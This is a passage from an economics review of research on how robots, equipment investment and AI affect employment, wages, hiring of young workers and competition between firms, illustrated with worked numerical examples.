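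Few occupations today depend so heavily on one task. Freund and Mann sorted the tasks in O\*NET into 38 categories and estimated how much time each occupation spends on them. A single category takes up more than half of working time in only 2 per cent of occupations. A technology that does one kind of task is therefore unlikely to repeat what happened to the operators. AI that can do many kinds of task could repeat it, because it raises mean exposure and leaves workers few other tasks to move to.

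### Tasks that depend on one another

Both the formula and the usual exposure scores ignore the order in which people do their tasks. AT&T shows why this matters. Inventors had a working automatic switch in the early 1890s, but the company's engineers did not recommend it for large cities until 1917. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay to the links between switching and nearly every other activity in the business. The company had to adapt the technology and its organisation to each other before it could replace the operators.

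With AI, links between tasks can also speed up automation. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI drafts the report, someone has to check the draft. If AI also fetches the data and builds the analysis, that person still checks only the draft. A run of consecutive AI tasks, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, needs one check at the end, however long it is.

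A firm may give AI a task that a person could do in less time, because one check can cover several AI tasks in a row. Suppose that a check takes 10 minutes, that AI gets each task right nine times in ten, and that a failure means another attempt and another check. Building an analysis with AI and checking it separately then takes 11.1 minutes of human time on average (10 / 0.9), while an analyst can build it by hand in 5 minutes. Drafting the report with AI also takes 11.1 minutes, so the two tasks take 16.1 minutes if the analyst does the first and AI does the second. If AI does both and a single check covers them, they take 12.3 minutes on average (10 / 0.81), which saves almost 4 minutes.

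Two jobs with the same number of tasks that AI can do may therefore lose very different amounts of human work. If those tasks follow one another, a firm can hand the whole sequence to AI. In what Demirer and colleagues call a fragmented job, the tasks AI can do alternate with tasks that only people can do, so each task given to AI needs its own check, and some are not worth automating.

A test of this idea used exposure scores, records of how people use Anthropic's AI models, and two sources for the order of tasks: business processes written down by practitioners, and a sequence that a language model generated for each occupation. With both sources, AI did consecutive tasks far more often than would happen by chance. People were more likely to use AI for a task when they also used it for the tasks next to it. Among workflows with the same share of exposed tasks, people used AI for fewer of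 those tasks when they were more scattered. Because the two sources agree, it is unlikely that the language model's ordering created the pattern. These are correlations in the use of AI, and they do not show what happened to employment.

The theory also implies that automation comes in jumps. While AI is unreliable, a small improvement changes little, because AI would still fail too often over a long chain of tasks. Once AI becomes reliable enough, the firm hands over several tasks at once, including some that people had done well. A job may therefore change little through several years of better AI and then change abruptly. Demirer and colleagues do not predict whether the jobs that remain will be broader or narrower. When AI takes over skilled tasks, it becomes cheaper to give one person a wide range of duties, but it may also become easier to pass work between people.

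### When freed time leads to more output

When automation takes over a task, workers often spend the freed time on other parts of the same job, which Freund and Mann call job transformation. There were still many weavers after the power loom arrived, but they spent more of their day fixing mechanical faults and watching several looms. Machinists who once positioned tools by hand moved on to programming and monitoring computer-controlled machines. In Freund and Mann's model, workers divide the freed time among the remaining tasks in proportion to the time they already spent on each. Suppose a clerk spends 50 per cent of the week processing information, 30 per cent with customers and 20 per cent coordinating colleagues. If information processing were fully automated, the clerk would spend 60 per cent of the week with customers and 40 per cent coordinating colleagues.

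This assumes there is enough useful work of those kinds to fill the week. The model explains pay and holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it doesn't determine how many clerks the firm will want. If customers call no more often than before, the firm can serve them with fewer clerks, each doing the transformed job.

Even where there is more work to do, another task may limit how much gets finished. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software engineering at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of code, projects and meetings. Firms introduced AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some firms, so the researchers could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. Coding assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, had small effects.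 Coding agents, which carry out longer assignments with little supervision, raised the number of lines written by 30 per cent and the number of code changes submitted for review by 23 per cent.

Finished work increased much less. Chen and Stratton counted the items that engineering teams completed and put into use, and found a small increase that was not statistically significant. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. The items had not become larger either, judging by how long they were expected to take. Code review, where engineers check one another's changes before release, held up the work. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

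Review can absorb most of the gain from writing code faster. Suppose that engineers spend 60 per cent of their time writing code and 40 per cent reviewing it, and that AI lets them write 30 per cent more per hour. If review takes as long as before, each change needs 14 per cent less time in total, and the team can release 16 per cent more. If each review takes 20 per cent longer, the gain shrinks to 6 per cent. If each takes 35 per cent longer, the extra review time uses up all the time saved in writing.

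A bottleneck in review limits how far the firm can expand, but it also protects jobs, because the firm still needs people to review. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent for the whole workforce, but a fall of up to 13.8 per cent among engineers would be consistent with their data.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains in coding led to smaller gains in released software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so firms replace little human effort when AI becomes cheaper. The number of new apps on four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not rise. This suggests that demand can limit the gains from AI even when review does not.

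Researchers expect better AI to ease the bottleneck in review, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school. If review in the example above also became 30 per cent faster, each change would take 23 per cent less of the engineers' time. The firm could then release 30 per cent more software with the same staff, or the same amount with 23 per cent fewer engineers. Its choice would depend on how much more software its customers wanted to buy.

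## Which workers gain and lose: skill, occupation and age

Total employment at a firm can rise while one group of workers shrinks, as in the earlier example of production workers and others, because the firm may hire different kinds of workers as sales grow from those who did the automated work. A group may also stay the same size while some of its members lose their jobs to newcomers with different skills.

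### Skill groups at firms that adopted robots

In Humlum's Danish records, employment at firms that adopted robots rose by about 10 per cent and the wage bill by about 8 per cent. Production workers' share of the wage bill fell by 20 per cent (from 50 per cent to 40, for example), so their combined pay was about 14 per cent lower than it otherwise would have been (1.08 × 0.80 = 0.86). If they earned half of all pay beforehand, the combined pay of everyone else rose by about 30 per cent.

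Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021), in *The Robot Revolution*, used records of robot imports to identify Canadian firms that had adopted robots. Total employment rose at these firms too, but they employed fewer mid-skilled workers and more low- and high-skilled workers. They also employed fewer managers. Dixon and colleagues explain this by arguing that robots make production more uniform, which leaves supervisors with less to check. Employment in an occupation can thus fall even if robots do none of its tasks, and an exposure score based on what robots can do would not capture this effect.

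The Canadian pattern resembles the case Acemoglu and Loebbing describe, in which machines take over moderately complex tasks and people keep the simplest ones. It does not necessarily contradict the Danish result, because the occupational category "production worker" includes several levels of skill.

Automation does not always hurt the same skill group. Early textile machines displaced skilled artisans, whereas Restrepo points out that robots and software have more recently taken tasks from middle-wage workers. He expects automation to lower a group's real wages and employment if its members cannot move to other tasks and the productivity gains are modest. The groups that lost from robots are therefore a poor guide to who will lose from AI.

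### Workers already at the firm

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) tracks individual workers rather than whole skill groups. It follows Dutch workers who had been at their firm for at least three years when it automated, meaning that the firm spent at least three times its usual amount on automation services in a year. It compares them with similar workers at firms that automated later. Over the next five years, workers at the automating firms lost a total of about 10 per cent of one year's income, or 4,000 euros for someone earning 40,000 euros a year.

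Most of this loss came from time out of work rather than lower daily pay, so the average probably combines large losses for a few people with small ones for the rest. The average would be the same if one worker in ten lost a full year's pay and the other nine lost nothing.

Older workers seem to fare worst. According to *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023), both the Danish and the Dutch research found losses for production workers, especially older ones. A younger production worker can retrain for a technical job and benefit for decades, but a 58-year-old has little time to recover the cost of retraining.

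In Germany, by contrast, robots raised the earnings of workers already in their jobs but harmed new entrants, according to a study by Dauth and co-authors cited by Kogan and colleagues. Employers can reduce a group of workers by dismissing some of them, which hurts people who already have jobs, or by not replacing those who leave, which hurts people looking for their first job. The Dutch study follows only existing employees, so it cannot detect the second kind of loss.

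### Patents that save labour and patents that augment it

Research on robots covers a narrow range of technology, mostly in factories. To cover more, Kogan and colleagues used the text of US patents. They used GPT-4 to classify each occupation's tasks as routine or non-routine, then measured how closely each kind of task resembled the wording of breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. They count a technology as labour-saving for an occupation if it resembles the occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones. For instance, a patent for matching invoices to payments would be labour-saving for a bookkeeper.

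This classification rests on an assumption, because a patent's wording does not show whether employers used the invention to replace workers. What happened to workers afterwards provides a partial check on that assumption. Kogan and colleagues linked the scores to US Social Security earnings records from the early 1980s onward, so they could follow people who changed employer, industry or occupation. They then compared workers with similar characteristics and past earnings but different exposure to new patents.

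An increase in a worker's exposure to labour-saving technology from the median to the 90th percentile reduced their earnings growth over five years by 2.5 percentage points and raised their probability of involuntary job loss by 1.2 points. The records do not identify dismissals, so the researchers counted a change of employer as involuntary if it came with an unusually bad change in earnings. The losses were similar for blue-collar and white-collar workers and varied little with age, education or pay relative to colleagues.

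Labour-augmenting technology also reduced the earnings of exposed workers, by 1.3 percentage points for the same increase in exposure. These losses fell mainly on older, white-collar and highly paid workers. Those in the top 5 per cent of pay among comparable workers lost 4.2 percentage points, while those in the lower half had no statistically significant loss. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to the skills that workers acquire on a particular generation of technology. For example, an expert in the old design software has more to lose from its replacement than a colleague who never mastered it.

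Employment in the exposed occupations fell with labour-saving technology, but both employment and wages rose with labour-augmenting technology. An occupation can therefore grow and pay better while some of its most experienced workers earn less, because new entrants receive most of the gains.

Kogan and colleagues expect AI to displace workers mainly in office and administrative jobs, and to some extent in production and transport, though they call these estimates highly speculative. The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks is less useful for AI than for earlier software.

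### AI and workers aged 22 to 25

The most detailed evidence on AI and age comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that were in the data throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by their GPT-4 exposure score.

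Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations. In the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The same gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

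Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall. The decline among young workers was steeper for women than for men, partly because more women work in exposed occupations.

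The gap among young workers opened because hiring slowed more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Both hiring and departures have slowed across the American labour market since 2022. Departures of young workers slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so a wave of dismissals can't explain the gap. Base pay changed little in comparison, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

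Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished automation from augmentation using the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. A one-standard-deviation increase in automating use was associated with about 10 per cent lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 per cent lower for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 per cent lower for those aged 50 and over. Augmenting use had no significant association with employment growth for the youngest group, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. The index covers only Claude users, who may not use AI as employers do, but the association with automating use also appears in newer releases.

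Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. Accountants, for example, learn the accounting rules in training but learn from experience which clients tend to leave things out. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster where tacit knowledge matters. Only the second pattern remains statistically significant after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation.

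This does not necessarily contradict the finding that older and better-paid workers lose most from labour-augmenting technology, because the two studies measure different things. Kogan and colleagues follow individuals, while the payroll study counts how many people of a given age work in an occupation. If a firm replaces one 50-year-old analyst with another who is better at using AI, the count stays the same.

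### Education, earlier trends and the choice of data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The main difficulty is separating the effect of AI exposure from that of education. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, so comparing exposed with unexposed jobs is close to comparing graduate with non-graduate jobs. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and by 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates.

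The smaller figure, which adjusts for the share of graduates, is better if graduates' jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Exposed jobs also lost young workers in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers are graduates, so a decline in the quality of graduates cannot explain all of the losses.

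Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, probably because office staff could work from home. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic rise by late 2022, when a simple recovery from the pandemic would have ended. The other 17 took relative employment below its level of 2018 and 2019.

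The results also depend on the statistical model. An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), reported a relative decline of 16 per cent. It compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month, to remove the effect of anything that affects a whole firm equally. Since then the researchers have improved how they match job titles to occupations. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but they have become more sensitive to modelling choices, and their precision varies with the sample. The new headline figure of 19 per cent avoids this problem because it uses no model, but it also doesn't control for other possible causes.

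Other explanations account for less of the gap. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the estimate unchanged, because rate-sensitive occupations such as construction tend to have low AI exposure. Controlling for remote work reduces it from 18 points to between 15 and 17. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explains much more, seemingly because they used different data, from online profiles and job advertisements. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, which is consistent with an effect of AI, although these states may differ in other ways.

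Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in two public sources: the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government statistics on hiring and employment by industry, and the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. In the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13 per cent in exposed industries and rose by about 9 per cent in others. This implies a fall of 20 per cent in exposed industries relative to the others, almost the same as in the payroll study. Subtracting the corresponding gap for workers aged 35 to 44 leaves 16 per cent. The table compares this figure with the other estimates.

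| Data | Comparison | Relative change for young workers |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, November 2022 to June 2026 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Most and least exposed occupations | −18 points |
| The same, allowing for the share of graduates | Most and least exposed occupations | −9 points |
| ADP payrolls, 2022 to 2024 | Most and least exposed occupations | −13 points |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | Most and least exposed occupations | −2 points |
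| Workforce Indicators, to the end of 2025 (Meng and Chen) | Exposed and other industries, young and older workers | −16% |
| Population Survey, to September 2026, national totals | Exposed and other occupations, young and older workers | −12% |
| The same, giving equal weight to each occupation in each state and month | Exposed and other occupations, young and older workers | −2% |

The last two rows come from the same survey. National totals give large occupations more weight, so changes in a few of them may explain the gap between the two estimates. The smaller estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

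The difference between the payrolls and the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, is harder to explain. Both cover the same years and use the same comparison, and they agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap exceeds 20 points in each. In education, health and public administration, young workers' employment grew much faster in exposed jobs according to the survey, but more slowly according to the payrolls. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents explain some of this difference. The payroll sample also includes few firms with fewer than ten employees, so young people may have found exposed jobs at employers outside it.

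Meng and Chen also applied their method to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermath, and found relative declines of 15 and 18 per cent for young workers in exposed industries. Generative AI did not exist then, so a decline of this size can have other causes. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, which does not seem to have happened this time.

### Unemployment and hiring

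If young people are losing access to exposed jobs, one might expect graduates to have more trouble finding work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the Current Population Survey. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Matching the months matters because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

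Unemployment among these graduates did not rise significantly in 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted what they call the sidelined unemployed, who want a job but are not actively looking for one. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the broader rate also shows no increase in 2026.

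Much of the apparent conflict with the payroll study arises because the two studies measure different outcomes. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but does not count towards employment in exposed jobs in the payroll data. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 in the payroll records fell by only 1.9 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. Even if that whole fall had turned into unemployment, and the number of young people wanting work had stayed the same, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about two percentage points over three and a half years. Part of that rise would already be present in the earlier summers used as the baseline.

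Young people without degrees are an imperfect comparison group for young graduates, because many of them also work in exposed jobs, such as receptionist and office clerk. If AI reduces hiring for both groups, comparing them hides the effect. Older graduates are a better comparison group, because employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs has not fallen so far. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to older graduates either. This is evidence against a large effect on young graduates' chances of finding any job, but it is little evidence about whether the job they find uses their degree.

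Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. Remote work and AI exposure are hard to separate in France too. According to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate there.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Contract terminations also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

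A large fall in hiring can therefore leave the number of employees almost unchanged. Suppose an employer has 100 young staff, and each year 30 leave and 30 are hired. If only 20 leave and 20 are hired, hiring has fallen by a third but there are still 100 jobs. Staff are safer in their jobs than before, while people looking for work face a third fewer vacancies. The 75,000 missing hires therefore do not mean that 75,000 jobs were lost, and some may be missing only because fewer people left.

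Canadian evidence for an effect of AI is weaker. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). The Bank of Canada also found few signs of a large effect, but some indications that certain people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations (*Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA*).

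The Canadian and American conclusions may differ because of what happened to employment in the less exposed jobs. In the American payrolls, young workers' employment fell by 11 per cent in exposed jobs and grew by 10 per cent in less exposed ones, a relative gap of 19 per cent. If employment in the less exposed jobs had instead fallen by 8 per cent, the gap would have been only 3 per cent, and most economists would have blamed the fall in exposed jobs on a weak labour market.

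Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not would avoid some of these problems, but the ADP records are anonymous and do not show which employers have adopted it. Researchers in Denmark can link workers to their workplaces, and Meng and Chen note that Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early-career employment there that was specific to firms that had adopted AI.

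## Product demand and competition between firms

A firm that has automated some of its work can employ more people only if it sells more output. Aghion and colleagues argue in their survey that this usually happens. In their account, automation lowers the firm's costs, and the firm passes at least part of the saving on to customers through lower prices or better quality. Customers then buy much more, and producing the extra output takes more workers than the machines displaced. If any of these steps fails, the firm may employ fewer people after automating.

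### Costs and prices

Evidence that automation lowers costs is mixed. Economists usually test for this by measuring total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from its labour, materials and machinery combined. Acemoglu and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2015 this productivity grew by 2.4 per cent more at French firms that bought robots than at similar firms that didn't. When they gave large employers more weight, the difference disappeared. However, they measured output by revenue, which understates the gain at a firm that cuts its prices.

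*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) found small productivity gains among Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots, and only among those that also exported. An earlier version attributed much larger gains to robots. According to VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, average productivity in the sample tripled between 1990 and 2016, but would only have doubled without robots. Because the estimates changed so much between versions, they are weak evidence about the size of the productivity gains.

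Prices are easier to observe, because customs records show the value and quantity of what firms export. In *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022) followed French manufacturers before and after unusually large investments in industrial equipment, and found that export prices fell by about 10 per cent within four years. The result was the same with the narrowest product categories that French customs uses, which suggests that the fall did not come from firms exporting more of their cheaper models. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that robot adopters' export prices fell by between 1 and 6 per cent relative to those of other exporters. Only the larger figure, which gives more weight to large employers, is statistically distinguishable from zero.

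Firms seem to keep part of the saving. In the French equipment study, 10 per cent more equipment raised sales by about 4 per cent and profits by 8 to 11 per cent. The formula for a single firm, however, assumes that customers receive the whole productivity gain. In the worked example, the firm with 1,000 employees and a demand elasticity of 8 cut its price by 1.8 per cent and added 35 jobs. If it keeps half the gain as profit, it cuts its price by only 0.9 per cent. The scale effect then falls from 144 jobs to 72, and the firm loses 37 jobs overall.

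### How strongly customers respond

Economists can infer the demand elasticity from how revenue changes when prices fall. If the price falls by 1 per cent, the firm sells *ε* per cent more units but earns 1 per cent less on each, so its revenue rises by about *ε* − 1 per cent. In French industries, 1 per cent more equipment raised revenue by 0.8 to 1.0 per cent and was associated with a fall in prices of about 0.18 per cent. This implies an elasticity between about 5.5 and 6.5, and Aghion and colleagues use 6.25. The calculation is rough, because the revenue figure is an instrumental-variable estimate and the price figure is a simple correlation.

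An elasticity of this size is plausible for customers who can choose between similar products from different countries. Christian Broda and David Weinstein estimate that elasticity at 7.5 on average, and Ina Simonovska and Michael Waugh estimate it at 4.2. Between whole industries it is much lower, close to 1. A builder will readily switch from Italian to French steel pipes to save a few per cent, but if all pipes become cheaper, the builder will not put many more of them in a house.

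The demand elasticity a firm faces therefore depends on how many firms automate. A pipe maker that automates alone can win customers from all the others. If they all automate and cut their prices together, none can take customers from the others, so the industry's elasticity applies. At an elasticity of 1, the firm in the worked example loses 9 per cent of its jobs instead of gaining 3.5 per cent.

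An industry's elasticity can also change over time. The survey by Aghion and colleagues cites the economist James Bessen's 2019 article *Automation and jobs* for the point that growth from automation lasts only until markets become saturated. To see why, suppose that labour is the only cost of making a shirt, workers earn 20 euros an hour, and the number of shirts a village buys each week is 100 minus the price in euros.

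| Hours of work per shirt | Price in euros | Shirts sold | Demand elasticity | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 4.00 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 1.50 | 120 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 120 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | 80 |

Each improvement saves one hour per shirt. The first raises total work by half, because many people could not afford a shirt before. The second leaves total work unchanged, and the third reduces it by a third, because by then most people have nearly all the shirts they want. Employment peaks when the elasticity of demand falls to 1. This threshold is well below the 6.1 in the earlier example because here labour is the whole cost and the machines are free.

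The same technology can therefore add jobs in a young market and remove them in a mature one, and a forecast based on the years of growth will miss the point where employment starts to fall. Data on single firms may not show saturation, because a firm in a saturated market can still grow by taking customers from others.

### Output and employment at adopters

The Spanish data cover the longest period of any of these studies. They come from a survey of about 1,900 manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016, which asked about robots every four years. Among almost 100 firms that stayed in the survey throughout, those that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their employment by more than 50 per cent over the next 18 years, while those that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20 per cent. Much of this gap probably has little to do with robots, because the firms that went on to adopt them were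 already larger and more productive.

Koch and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each firm with itself before and after adoption, and by reweighting the sample. They estimated each firm's probability of adopting robots from its size, growth, productivity and other characteristics, then gave more weight to firms whose actual choice was less likely. An adopter with a 10 per cent probability of adopting counts ten times, while one with an 80 per cent probability counts 1.25 times. After this adjustment, adopters and non-adopters are similar in these characteristics, though they may still differ in ways the survey did not record.

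Robots raised output at the firms that adopted them by almost 25 per cent within four years, and employment by about 10 per cent. Each unit of output took about 12 per cent less labour than before (1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88), but output grew enough that employment still rose. Employment of low-skilled workers rose too, and adopters were no more likely than other firms to make large-scale redundancies. Employment also grew at adopters that did not export, although they might be expected to find fewer new customers.

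In France, the 598 robot adopters among 55,390 manufacturers increased their value added by about 20 per cent relative to similar firms. Their hours of work rose by 11 per cent when all firms counted equally, but by 5.4 per cent when Acemoglu and colleagues weighted firms by employment. The weighted figure is a better guide to how many jobs adopters added, because a 10 per cent increase adds 500 jobs at a firm with 5,000 employees but only 5 at a firm with 50. Neither estimate uses an instrument, so firms may have bought robots because they expected to grow.

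The French equipment study uses a shift-share instrument based on each firm's foreign suppliers of machines. Nobody records the price of a machine adjusted for its quality, so Aghion and colleagues infer changes in that price from trade. If Dutch food-processing machines gain market share in Switzerland and in EU countries other than France, Dutch makers have probably become better or cheaper. The researchers measured such changes for 185 types of machine from 149 countries and territories, and used each firm's suppliers in 1996–2000 to determine how much it stood to benefit. Firms rarely change suppliers, and those that imported machines for 15 years kept the same main supplier for 13.2 years on average.

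With this instrument, 10 per cent more equipment raised a firm's employment by 3.7 per cent over five years, and its sales by about the same. Average wages did not change. The supplier changes did not predict how fast firms had grown in earlier years, which makes it less likely that the suppliers' customers were growing anyway. The result covers everything that French accounts list as industrial equipment, and economists disagree about how much of that is automation.

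### Business stealing

Part of the gain that these studies measure may be business stealing, as with the two chair makers. Suppose an industry has 1,000 jobs, 300 of them at firms that adopt robots. The adopters grow by 10 per cent, to 330 jobs, and take customers from the other firms, which shrink by 5 per cent, from 700 jobs to 665. A study comparing the two groups would find that adopters outgrew their competitors by 15 percentage points, but the industry now has 995 jobs, five fewer than before.

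A small percentage loss at the non-adopters is enough to cancel the adopters' gain because the non-adopters employ more people. In the example, industry employment falls if the non-adopters lose more than 4.3 per cent of their jobs. Employment should fall if total sales stay the same, because adopters need less labour to fill the orders they take from competitors. It can grow only if lower prices bring in enough sales that no firm would have made otherwise.

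Koch and colleagues found that when robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to a half, Spanish firms without robots lose about 10 per cent of their jobs, and more of them go out of business. The job loss is as large as the job gain at firms that adopt robots, which the researchers measured relative to other firms in the same industry.

For France, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the losses by comparing firms in the same main industry that sold different mixes of products. Suppose two firms mainly make metal furniture, but one also makes metal doors. If robots are common among door makers, the firm that makes both products faces more competition from firms that use robots. A 10-percentage-point increase in robot adoption by competitors reduced a firm's employment by 2.5 per cent. It did not change the firm's labour share, which suggests that the firm had lost orders rather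 than automated.

French adopters accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. On these estimates, their growth added 0.7 per cent to industry employment, while losses at their competitors reduced it by 3.9 per cent, for a net fall of 3.2 per cent. Comparing firms within broader industries shrinks the estimated net fall to 1.2 per cent, so its size is uncertain. Comparing whole industries gives a fall of between 1.4 and 2.6 per cent for the same amount of adoption, but these estimates are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. None of the figures includes jobs that cheaper products may have created in other industries.

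The paper also derives the conditions under which an adopter grows while total employment falls. In its model, which treats the whole economy as one industry, this happens when the cost saving per automated task lies between two limits:

1 / ((*ε* − 1) × *s*) < saving < 1 / ((1 + *κ*) × *s*),

where *ε* is the demand elasticity that a single firm faces, *s* is the labour share, and *κ* is the percentage by which the supply of machines rises when their price rises by 1 per cent. The saving is in logarithms. Below the lower limit, the adopter wins too few customers to make up for displacement. Above the upper limit, automation raises output so much that employment grows in the economy as a whole.

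With a demand elasticity of 8, a labour share of 0.6 and *κ* equal to 1, the limits correspond to cost reductions of about 21 and 57 per cent. The 30 per cent saving in the worked example falls between them. A typical industrial robot could therefore increase employment at the firm that buys it but reduce employment overall.

### When competitors are abroad

Business stealing reduces a country's employment less if many of the competitors are foreign. Suppose that all the adopters in the industry of 1,000 jobs are French, and that of the 700 jobs at other firms, 200 are in France and 500 are abroad. The adopters still gain 30 jobs and the other firms still lose 5 per cent of theirs. French employment rises from 500 to 520, because only 10 of the lost jobs were in France, while employment abroad falls from 500 to 475. The industry as a whole still loses five jobs, but a study using only French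 data would find a 4 per cent gain.

Aghion and colleagues explain their results for French industries in this way. Using the same supplier changes as for single firms, they estimate that 10 per cent more equipment raises an industry's employment by 9.3 per cent. This is more than twice the firm-level figure of 3.7 per cent, although business stealing should make the effect smaller for an industry than for a firm. New firms account for much of the difference. Among firms that existed throughout the period, the increase is 5.9 per cent, and its margin of error includes the firm-level figure. The survey reports estimates from an earlier version of the study, which were about 4 per cent for firms and 6 per cent for industries.

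If foreign competitors bear the losses, the gain should be larger in industries with many imports. To test this, the researchers split French industries at the median share of imports in consumption and compared their growth between 1996 and 2017. In industries above the median, 10 per cent more equipment went with 4.0 per cent more employment. In the others the figure was 1.7 per cent, which is not distinguishable from zero. There was no such difference at the level of individual firms, as one would expect, since a firm can also take customers from domestic competitors.

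This supports the explanation, but not very strongly. The test does not use an instrumental variable, and the standard errors are large enough that the 2.3 percentage point gap in employment could be due to chance. The corresponding gap in sales is clearer, at 5.1 per cent against 1.9 per cent.

Trade may also explain part of the contrast between Europe and the United States, where Acemoglu and Restrepo found job losses from robots. American manufacturers have a larger home market and face less foreign competition, so those that adopt robots take more of their new business from other American firms. The results of *Robots and Work*, a study of American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, fit this explanation. Employment at plants that adopted robots rose by about 15 per cent relative to similar plants, while non-adopters lost jobs. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, leaving almost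 no effect on industry employment.

Both French studies cover manufacturing, so trade cannot explain why they disagree about industries. However, they examine different technologies. Robots account for less than 0.3 per cent of spending on equipment, according to work by Efraim Benmelech and Michał Zator that Aghion and colleagues cite, and half of French robot imports go to the car industry. The robot study also covers only firms that were active from 2010 to 2015, so it misses jobs at new firms, which contribute much of the gain in the equipment study. Robots could therefore have reduced total employment in French industry while equipment investment as a whole increased it.

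One country can gain at the expense of foreign competitors, but not all countries can do so at once. If Italian and German firms buy the same machines as French ones, French products lose their price advantage and customers have no reason to switch to them. Aghion and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to domestic employment and leave open what happens across countries.

### AI tools for online sellers in China

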